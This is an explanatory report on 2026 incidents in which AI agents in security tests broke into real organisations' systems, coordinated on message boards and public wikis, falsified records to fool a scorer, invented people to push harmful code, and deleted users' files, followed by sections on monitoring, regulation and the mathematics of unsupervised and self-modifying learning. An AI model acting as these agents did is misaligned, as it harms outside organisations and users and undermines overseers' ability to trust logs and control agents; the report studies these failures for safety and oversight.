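The alert on 19 July came eight days after the break-in began, and the agents triggered it by interfering with OpenAI's own systems, not by attacking Hugging Face. If they had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face. Hugging Face had found the intrusion within days, largely with its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

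Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, then examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

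The researchers also found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the records examined. In their reasoning, the agents described this as a way to fool the test's automatic scorer, never people. The falsification still weakens any plan to supervise agents by reading their logs afterward.

For the review, the researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7–13 July and did not examine how the company had responded. OpenAI could remove confidential information. The researchers say that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had dictated these terms. The review is good evidence of what the agents did that week but weak evidence about the two months before it.

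### The monitoring OpenAI added

Before the incident, OpenAI had programs that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, and flag signs of misconduct. These monitors covered many of its training runs but not the tests in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company already knew what this incident looked like, and the monitors may miss one that looks different.

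OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more powerful Astra models, the rule also covers all other internal work in which they use tools. The most serious alerts go to a person, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed one to stop it. Half an hour also seems short enough to make a difference, because Wijk and colleagues found that the July message board took a few hours to attract its first 50 agents, and the break-in came more than two days later. However, the agents keep running if nobody answers the alert. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down automatically.

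The company also locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### Agents on public wikis

On 4 September, four outside researchers described another group of OpenAI agents, which had been using a public German wiki for software developers as a message board. The agents had a web-research task and permission to read the internet but not to write on it (Clark, *Import AI 472*, 2026). The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Counts of the agents' posts range from about 17,000 to nearly 20,000.

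Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the agents' first posts to May and their discovery to 2 June, when a volunteer moderator became the first person known to notice them. The activity surged two weeks later. It took another three months for the public to learn that the agents were OpenAI's.

Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The company confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wikis in this way, and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour. According to tbreak, it disputed that this was hacking and denied that its lawyers had discouraged a wider investigation. The episode is a clear failure of supervision because the agents were writing where OpenAI meant them only to read, although the task was harmless and so were most of the messages,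 in which agents mainly traded answers.

Other researchers soon found similar traces elsewhere. Reuters counted at least ten more sites, including a wiki that a chemistry teacher set up in 2008 and a hobbyists' site about text-editing software. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Much of this is unconfirmed, and nobody has tied most of it to a particular company. Many of the sites were obscure, so agents could have written on them unnoticed for a long time.

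### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

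Each model had to find a piece of secret information hidden in a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. Neither company knew, and nobody was monitoring the runs in real time.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them all on 23 and 24 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In the most damaging case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model affected 15 outside systems in about an hour, before a public website's automatic security checks removed what the model had posted.

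A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The incident went unnoticed for about seven months because the first search had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from many kinds of training and testing and found no other case as serious.

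The company has since added monitors that can block an action as it happens, and says they reliably catch this behaviour. A second kind of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to make the same mistake.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and developers had let AISI switch off their misuse filters.

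In ten of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to vouch for the code, but the volunteer who maintained the project refused it. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

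The actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test itself, though one could have caught the agents sooner. It is now building one, and staff must now justify giving agents internet access rather than granting it by default.

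Agents took unapproved actions in ten of the 122 attempts, or about 8%. They took 19 such actions in total, but dividing that by 122 to get 16% would overstate the failure rate, because one agent took most of them. Mythos 5 took unapproved actions in nine of its 43 attempts (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in a combined 44 attempts.

Even these percentages are uncertain, because the attempts weren't independent. One agent left public messages and working accounts for others, and later agents used them. A single agent's behaviour could therefore raise the count for several attempts.

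### Why the two rates are not comparable

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 are about one in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but that doesn't show that the agents in its runs behaved that much worse.

AISI deliberately gave every agent in its tests internet access. In Anthropic's tests the access was accidental, and its first report does not give the number of runs in which the connection was open. If it was open in only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, the rate among those runs would be one in 167. BTW Media similarly argues that 141,006 is the number of runs reviewed, not a basis for a general failure rate.

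Both organisations ran models without the usual filters, but their other safeguards differed. Anthropic relied on isolation, which failed, and told its models they were offline. AISI did not isolate its agents from the internet or tell them to leave outsiders alone. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately.

The organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real system, while AISI counted unapproved actions, including failed ones. AISI's figure would probably be much lower by Anthropic's standard.

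Anthropic's second search shows that the incident rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Seven runs in 481 million records is a rate of about one in 69 million. The number of known cases rose, but the apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,900 because most of the added records came from work in which such an incident was much less likely.

### Lost files in ordinary use

Agents also cause damage outside tests, though it is usually more mundane. In July 2026, users of GPT-5.6 Sol around the world reported that it had deleted their files, and sometimes entire working databases, without their consent. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) attributes the losses to the model misreading its instructions and permissions, and notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks. The OECD is an intergovernmental economic organisation that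 keeps a public database of AI incidents.

These users had chosen to give an agent access to their data, so no barrier had to fail for the agent to reach it. A missing database is also easier to notice than an agent posting on an abandoned wiki, because people soon need the data.

### Whether the agents were "rogue"

Fatimah (2026) used the word "rogue" in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, the day after OpenAI's announcement, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* applied it to the British tests. Some security specialists think the word is misleading. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum of the firm Above Security called the incidents "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". Anthropic initially took a similar view of its own cases, which it considered closer to an operational failure than to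 a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend).

Human mistakes explain how the agents could reach outside systems, why nobody stopped them sooner, and why the tests went so much worse than normal use. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software from the customer version of the model, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

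Agents in the same situation behaved differently, which mistakes by the testers can't explain. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and refused to join. In all four of its runs in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system it was attacking was real and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

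Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from points within its incident, with clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has now withdrawn its first interpretation and describes the behaviour as recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model dismisses evidence that it should stop. This reversal deserves some weight because the earlier interpretation was more flattering to Anthropic's models.

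It is fair to call the agents "rogue" in the sense that they crossed limits they had recognised, but the word is misleading if it suggests they had a purpose unrelated to the tests, because no investigation has found one. Anthropic's models kept working on their assigned challenge, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to get a passing score by cheating, which is a form of reward hacking. OpenAI's agents also wasted their effort, because they kept attacking Hugging Face partly to learn how to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform.

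Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group learn more about the scorer, so "pursuing the task they were given" doesn't quite describe them either. OpenAI concluded that its agents too readily adopt goals from one another, and it has begun training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

The disagreement affects which fixes matter most. Better isolation would have prevented most of these incidents, and it is probably the quickest fix for tests. It helps much less when a customer deliberately connects an agent to email and company files, because that customer depends on how the agent behaves once it has access.

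### How often such incidents happen

One well-documented incident can prove that a type of failure is possible. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler judged that the first two companies' disclosures did not establish an industry-wide pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of failures and the total number of runs, and incident reports rarely give either.

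The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic searched because of an announcement by OpenAI, and it found its fourth case only after gathering more records. Volunteers found more wikis within hours of the first report. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The companies that publish detailed accounts may be more open than the others without having had more failures.

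Public databases have the same gaps, as well as errors of their own. The OECD's entry on the deleted files classifies the case as an "incident", meaning that harm occurred. Its machine-written entry on the Hugging Face break-in, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, classifies that case as only a "hazard", with no realised harm, even though the agents took credentials and private data. A count of harmful incidents in the database would therefore omit the best-documented case of the year.

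Surveys of companies can't fill the gap, especially when the surveyor sells protection against the problem. If a security vendor asked British firms whether an AI agent had ever caused them an incident, the answers would measure how many firms remembered one, by their own definitions. Firms that had noticed nothing would answer no, as would the two organisations that Anthropic's models entered. Firms with recent trouble might be more willing to take part.

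The percentage would also depend on how much each firm uses agents. If one task in 10,000 goes wrong, independently of the others, a firm that has run 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of having had an incident, while a firm that has run 20,000 has an 86% chance, even though its agents are just as reliable. A survey that reports only the share of affected firms would make the second firm's agents look far more dangerous. The survey could still be useful for learning what kinds of trouble firms notice, or whether they have a way to stop an agent.

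### The official response

No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode, as Fortune reported. The episode also fits poorly into the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, which OpenAI has signed. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

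The EU has gone further under its AI Act, which has let the European Commission enforce rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. By mid-October the Commission's AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

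*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal cases against the two companies in December, or decide in January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

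Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue its research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could regulate how these models behave when customers use them, but not the tests in which agents broke into other organisations' systems.

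## What mathematics proves about learning without labels

Mathematics can settle some questions that track records and incident reports leave open. Theorems about unsupervised learning can guarantee a good deal about how well an algorithm optimises the objective its developers gave it, but much less about whether a good score means a correct answer, because unlabelled data contain no correct answers to compare with.

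### What k-means guarantees

K-means is one of the most popular clustering methods, and it could do the customer grouping described earlier. A person chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm then looks for k centres with a low cost, which is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. As Conrads, Drexler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Local Search k-means++ with Foresight*, it starts with k centres, for example k random data points, and repeats two steps:

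1. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of its points.

Neither step can increase the sum of squared distances from the points to their centres. Step 1 never reassigns a point to a more distant centre, and step 2 moves each centre to the mean of its group, which is the position with the smallest sum of squared distances to the group's points. A finite set of points can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so with a fixed rule for ties the algorithm must eventually stop.

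The k-means algorithm may stop at a bad solution, though. For example, with k = 2 and the points (0,0), (1,0), (0,10) and (1,10), the best grouping pairs points with the same second coordinate, and the squared distances from the points to their centres add up to 1. But if the algorithm starts with centres at (0,0) and (1,0), it pairs points with the same first coordinate and moves the centres to (0,5) and (1,5). It stops there, with a sum of 100, because every point is already nearest to its own centre. Replacing the 10s with a larger number can make this sum arbitrarily large, while the best grouping's sum stays at 1.

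Software documentation and research papers have long stated that k-means reaches a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Li, Metel and Takeda (2025) disproved this in *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* with five points on a line: −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5. Starting from centres at 0 and 2.5, the algorithm puts the three lowest points in one group and stops when the squared distances from the points to their centres add up to 8.5. The point at 0 is then equally far from both centres, and moving it to the other group and recomputing the centres reduces the total to about 5.2. Their modified algorithm guarantees a local optimum by adding a check that takes little extra computation.

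Choosing better starting centres also helps. The k-means++ method picks them one at a time, selecting each point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. For the four points above, this reduces the chance of a bad start from one in three to one in 202. In general, the expected sum of squared distances from points to their nearest centres is at most the lowest possible sum multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of k.

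These guarantees cover only cost. Conrads and colleagues point out that even the lowest-cost grouping can be poor if k is wrong or the real groups aren't roughly round. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) adds that when the data are noisy, a low-cost grouping can still put many points in the wrong group.

### What next-word prediction guarantees

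A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Its log loss on a word is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that followed. The loss is 0.69 if q was 50% and 4.6 if q was 1%.

Let p be the true distribution of the data and m the model's distribution. The expected loss then has two parts, as *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) sets out:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖m)

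The entropy H(p) is the unpredictability of the data itself, which no model can reduce. The divergence KL(p‖m) measures how far the model is from the data. It is never negative and is zero only when m equals p, so the expected loss is lowest when the model matches the data exactly. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain that this also holds word by word, because a model with the right probability for every next word has the right probability for every whole text.

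The guarantee assumes that the model is flexible enough to match the data, that training finds the lowest loss, and that there is enough text to reveal the true distribution. With limited text, the best-fitting model copies the sample. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves this for a simple model that treats each context separately. The model's best predictions for each context are exactly the frequencies observed in that context.

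A system can match its data and still be wrong, for example when 70% of the texts that answer some question state the same error and 30% state the truth.

| Probability the model gives the error | Probability it gives the truth | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.611 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.950 |
| 1% | 99% | 3.227 |

The model that is nearly certain of the truth has by far the highest loss. Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 70% more precise. Training the model on its own confidence would probably make things worse, since it is more confident in the error than in the truth. Likewise, the falling pretraining loss that OpenAI has reported shows better prediction, not necessarily greater truthfulness.

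Real texts contain clues about their reliability, and a model can lower its loss by using them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) calculates the benefit for a simplified case. If half the texts are truthful and the other half choose at random between two answers, the lowest possible loss is 0.562 for a model that can't tell the two kinds of text apart, and 0.347 for a model that can and that knows the right answers. So next-word prediction can teach a model to recognise reliable writing, but it also rewards the model for continuing an unreliable text unreliably.

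Experiments give some idea of which errors survive training. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems that each appeared with one correct and one wrong solution. He then compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total it gave all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. A model that merely copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) gave the correct solution 59%. When one consistent false rule produced the errors, the figure was 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

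The model's preference then depended on how often each rule appeared. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it preferred it in 90%. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the truth did somewhat better against a different false rule. Still, the results fit the theory that training can partly filter out scattered mistakes but has no general way to filter out a consistent and common one.

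### Errors from error-free text

A language model trained only on true statements would still give some false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a birthday it has never seen, and a single mention gives it little to learn from. The paper's rough rule is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model will give false birthdays at least 20% of the time.

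The precise version, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss.

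The correction terms matter when there are few examples. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8% with a million examples, and about 18% with 100 million.

The formula still allows some AI systems to make no false statements. A program that always replies "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that only looks up answers in a correct database. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pre-trained model that never errs must be badly calibrated, so it gives up some of the accuracy that log loss rewards. That is often worthwhile for a system that runs unattended, but training on log loss alone doesn't produce such a model, so developers have to use some other method.

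### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

For clustering, there isn't even an agreed objective. Kleinberg (2002) therefore tried to specify what any sensible method should do, and in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* he proved that three simple conditions conflict. He treated a clustering method as a rule that takes the distances between points and returns a division of the points into groups. The conditions are:

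- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, some set of distances makes the method return it.
- **Consistency:** if distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the groups don't change.

No method meets all three conditions for two or more points. One way to see this is to suppose that such a method exists and derive a contradiction:

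1. By richness, some set of distances D makes the method put every point in a group of its own.
2. All of those distances are between groups, so by consistency the points stay separate if any of the distances grow.
3. By richness, another set of distances E makes the method put all the points in one group.
4. Multiply E by a number so large that every distance exceeds the corresponding one in D. By scale invariance there is still only one group, but by step 2 every point is alone.

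The argument relies on two extreme groupings, but excluding them would not solve the problem. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) describes a stronger result of Kleinberg's, that a method with scale invariance and consistency can never return both a grouping and a subdivision of it, even for different distances. If the method divides a shop's customers into regular and occasional ones for some distances, it can never divide them into regulars, occasional weekday shoppers and occasional weekend shoppers, whatever the distances.

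Kleinberg showed that any two of the conditions are compatible. He used single linkage, a method that starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. Which condition it fails depends on when it stops.

| When single linkage stops | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| When k groups remain | Richness |
| When the closest groups are more than a fixed distance apart | Scale invariance |
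| When the closest groups are more than a fixed fraction of the largest distance apart | Consistency |

Most replies to Kleinberg find fault with the consistency condition. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David give an example in which six clear groups move until they form three clumps. The consistency condition allows every move, yet three groups now describe the data better than six. They propose applying the conditions to a score for the quality of a grouping. Consistency then requires only that such moves don't lower the original grouping's score, and the scores of other groupings may rise more. They prove that several natural scores meet all three revised conditions.

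Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) consider that version too weak, because the best grouping may not remain the best. In *Clustering Redemption*, they require the groups to stay the same only if the natural number of groups does. They define that number as the k that gives the largest proportional reduction in the objective being minimised, compared with k − 1 groups. Single linkage then meets all the conditions. K-means meets them when the groups are of similar size and every point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) also reconciles a version of k-means with such conditions by assuming well-separated groups, but acknowledges that the gaps must be very large.

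*A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (2012) keeps consistency and weakens richness instead. A person fixes the number of groups, and the method only has to be able to produce every grouping with that number of groups.

These replies show that clustering is possible in a useful sense. Kleinberg's conditions were too strict, and consistency in particular forbids changes that a sensible analyst would make. But each reply requires someone to supply a quality score or the number of groups, or to have grounds for believing that the groups are far apart.

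### How units decide the groups

Scale invariance protects against a change of units only if the change multiplies all distances by the same factor. Most data sets mix different quantities. Suppose the four points from the k-means example describe parcels. The first coordinate is how many metres longer a parcel is than the shortest one, and the second is how many kilograms heavier it is than the lightest.

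| Grouping | Cost with length in metres | Cost with length in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Split by weight | 1 | 10,000 |
| Split by length | 100 | 100 |

With lengths in metres, the best grouping separates the light parcels from the heavy ones. Changing to centimetres multiplies the first coordinate by 100, and the best grouping now separates the short parcels from the long ones. The parcels are the same, and k-means could minimise its objective in both cases.

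Analysts often deal with this by dividing each quantity by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread. Here that turns the four points into the corners of a square, so both groupings score equally well and the result depends on the starting centres or the rule for breaking ties. Rescaling also amounts to judging that length and weight matter equally. The data can't determine which grouping is better, because that depends on what the grouping is for. A warehouse short of shelf space would probably sort by length, and one trying to prevent back injuries would sort by weight.

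### Why hidden causes are not unique

Some unsupervised methods try to recover the separate causes behind the data. Independent component analysis (ICA), for example, can extract individual voices from the recordings of several microphones in a room. It can recover the voices, except for their order and volume, if each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, the voices are independent, and at most one has a bell-curve distribution. Statisticians call such causes identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them.

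This breaks down when the causes can combine in arbitrary nonlinear ways, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999. A simple example shows why. Suppose a program draws pictures from two independent numbers, size (z₁) and brightness (z₂), each with a standard bell-curve distribution. Now define two new numbers:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are also independent and have the same bell-curve distribution. Size and brightness can be calculated from a and b, so a second program could start with a and b and draw exactly the same range of pictures. In that program, changing a alters both size and brightness. Nobody could tell which program drew the pictures, however many they saw. Causes with other distributions have the same problem, because one can convert each to a bell curve, mix them as above and convert them back.

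Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A disentangled representation describes data with a separate number for each cause, so that changing one cause changes only one number. Let z consist of two or more independent causes. They proved that infinitely many reversible functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though every part of f(z) depends on every part of z almost everywhere. The data therefore fit z and f(z) equally well as the true causes, but a representation that separates the parts of z must mix up the parts of f(z).

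The theorem holds even with infinite data, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) emphasises. But it applies to arbitrary data, and real images may have structure that happens to lead a particular method to the right answer. Locatello and colleagues also tested this possibility by training more than 12,000 models. They ran six methods on seven sets of simple images whose true causes were known, with six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting.

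On average, the method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the causes. Method and setting together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random starting point, which often let a run with a bad setting beat one with a good setting.

Some of the models were good, but finding them required labels. Scores that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructed its images, did not reliably identify the good ones. The researchers also used labels on one set of images to choose a setting and then applied it to another set. Judged by the same measure of success, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model only 59% of the time, compared with 81% when they stayed with the same images. The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem because the images were toy-like and newer methods may do better, but it makes it hard to argue that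 the theorem is irrelevant in practice.

### How side information restores uniqueness

Extra information can make the causes identifiable again. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) add an auxiliary variable, such as the time of recording, to each observation. They assume that the causes are independent at any given time and that their distributions change enough over time. Their method trains a model to distinguish real pairs of observation and time from pairs with the times shuffled. With unlimited data, it recovers each cause separately, but not their order or the scale on which each is measured.

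In the picture example, suppose size and brightness both have a variance of 1 in the morning, but the variance of size rises to 4 in the afternoon. Then a and b are still independent in the morning, but their correlation in the afternoon is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, so they can't be the separate causes. Without the times, some other mixture would still fit all the pictures taken together, by Locatello and colleagues' theorem. With the times, a mixture has to pass the test in every period, and enough varied periods rule out all the false ones.

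Besides time, side information can be a second view of the same object, such as another photograph, as *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) mentions. Side information can even help with causes that aren't independent overall. Ice cream sales and sunburn rise together in hot weather, but they may be unrelated among days with the same temperature. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which two signals depend on a shared variable and become independent once it is known.

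Restricting how the causes combine can also remove the need for side information. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves uniqueness for certain sparse combinations, in which each cause affects only some of the measurements.

All these results depend on assumptions that are hard to check when the causes are hidden. The original proofs with auxiliary variables also describe only what happens as the data grow without limit, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that they don't establish how many observations practitioners need.

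### The choices that replace labels

In supervised learning, people use labels to guide the model towards the right answers and to measure how often it is wrong. Without labels, other human decisions guide the model instead.

For a language model, the most important of these choices is probably the selection of text. If developers remove enough unreliable sources that only 30% of the remaining texts state the error, the model with the lowest loss gives the truth a probability of 70%. The same algorithm and theorem now favor the truth instead of the error, because the developers have in effect judged what is true, source by source instead of example by example. The choice of measurements, units and number of groups has a similar effect in clustering, as does the choice of side information and assumptions about how the causes behave when the task is to find hidden causes.

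None of these decisions does the second job, which still needs someone who knows or can find out the right answers. That job may not take many labels. By the 3/n rule used earlier for driverless cars, if 300 randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, as long as conditions stay the same.

However, the sample has to come from the cases the question is about. If engineers checked 300 of the network connections that the anomaly detector cut off overnight and found that all of them were attacks, they could put an upper limit on the share of its cut-offs that are mistakes, but they would learn nothing about the attacks it missed. To estimate how many it missed, they would have to check connections it allowed, and they would need far more than 300 if attacks are rare.

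## What mathematics proves about systems that modify themselves

The theorems about clustering and prediction concern procedures that stay fixed while they run. If a system can rewrite its own procedure, a guarantee has to cover versions that don't exist yet. One approach is to require a proof before every change. Another is to limit the whole range of versions that the changes could produce.

### The Gödel machine

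The Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), is the best-known design that requires a proof. It is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with a program for its ordinary work, a proof searcher, and a list of axioms, which are statements its proofs can assume.

The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. They also define a utility function, which scores how well things go. A typical one is the expected total of future rewards:

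u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher generates a candidate program together with a proof. Each line of the proof is an axiom, a recorded observation of the machine's own state, or a consequence of earlier lines, so the searcher can't write an invalid proof.
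2. The machine checks whether the proof ends with one particular kind of statement: that switching to the candidate at a given time has higher expected utility than continuing with the current code.
3. If it does, and that time hasn't passed, the machine hands control to the candidate.
4. The candidate may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching, so the proof must account for any better rewrite the searcher might find later. If a candidate rewrite doubles the speed of one routine and leaves the searcher alone, its proof may be short, because the machine gains speed now and can still look for other improvements. If the candidate deletes the searcher, the proof must also show that the gain is worth more than the discoveries the machine could no longer make.

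Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making the rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since a much better program may exist that the searcher would never have found.

Consistent axioms can also be false, in which case the guarantee may not hold for the real machine. Schmidhuber allows for uncertain surroundings and unreliable hardware with axioms about probabilities, but those probabilities can be wrong too.

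The theorem also takes the utility function as given. Schmidhuber considers the objection that the machine might replace its utility function with one that promises easy rewards. The machine can do this only if it first proves that the replacement is better according to the present function. This requirement protects a badly chosen function as much as a good one. If the reward is the number of software tests passed, the machine might prove that rewriting the tests raises its utility, and reward hacking would then be optimal under the theorem.

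### Why useful proofs are hard to find

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent list of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and these may include statements that a particular rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore rewrites it cannot prove useful, and that in some contrived environments it could never prove any rewrite useful.

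Even when a proof exists, finding it can take too long. The original searcher runs many short proof-writing programs and divides its time among them in proportion to probabilities assigned in advance. If the right program has probability P and needs f steps, the search takes on the order of f/P steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal because 1/P doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but 1/P can be enormous. With two equally likely instructions to choose from, a program of 100 instructions has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10³³ steps, or roughly 40 million years at 10¹⁸ steps per second.

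*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) points out that language models can propose a change along with a proof, so blind search is no longer the only option. A small checker can verify the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. The harder problem now is probably stating what to prove. A claim about a delivery robot's expected reward over its lifetime involves pedestrians, customers and weather, and nobody has adequate axioms for those.

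Narrower claims are easier to prove. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m. when the shops close at 8.30. Without working out the best route, it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives up on proof and tests its rewrites instead.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

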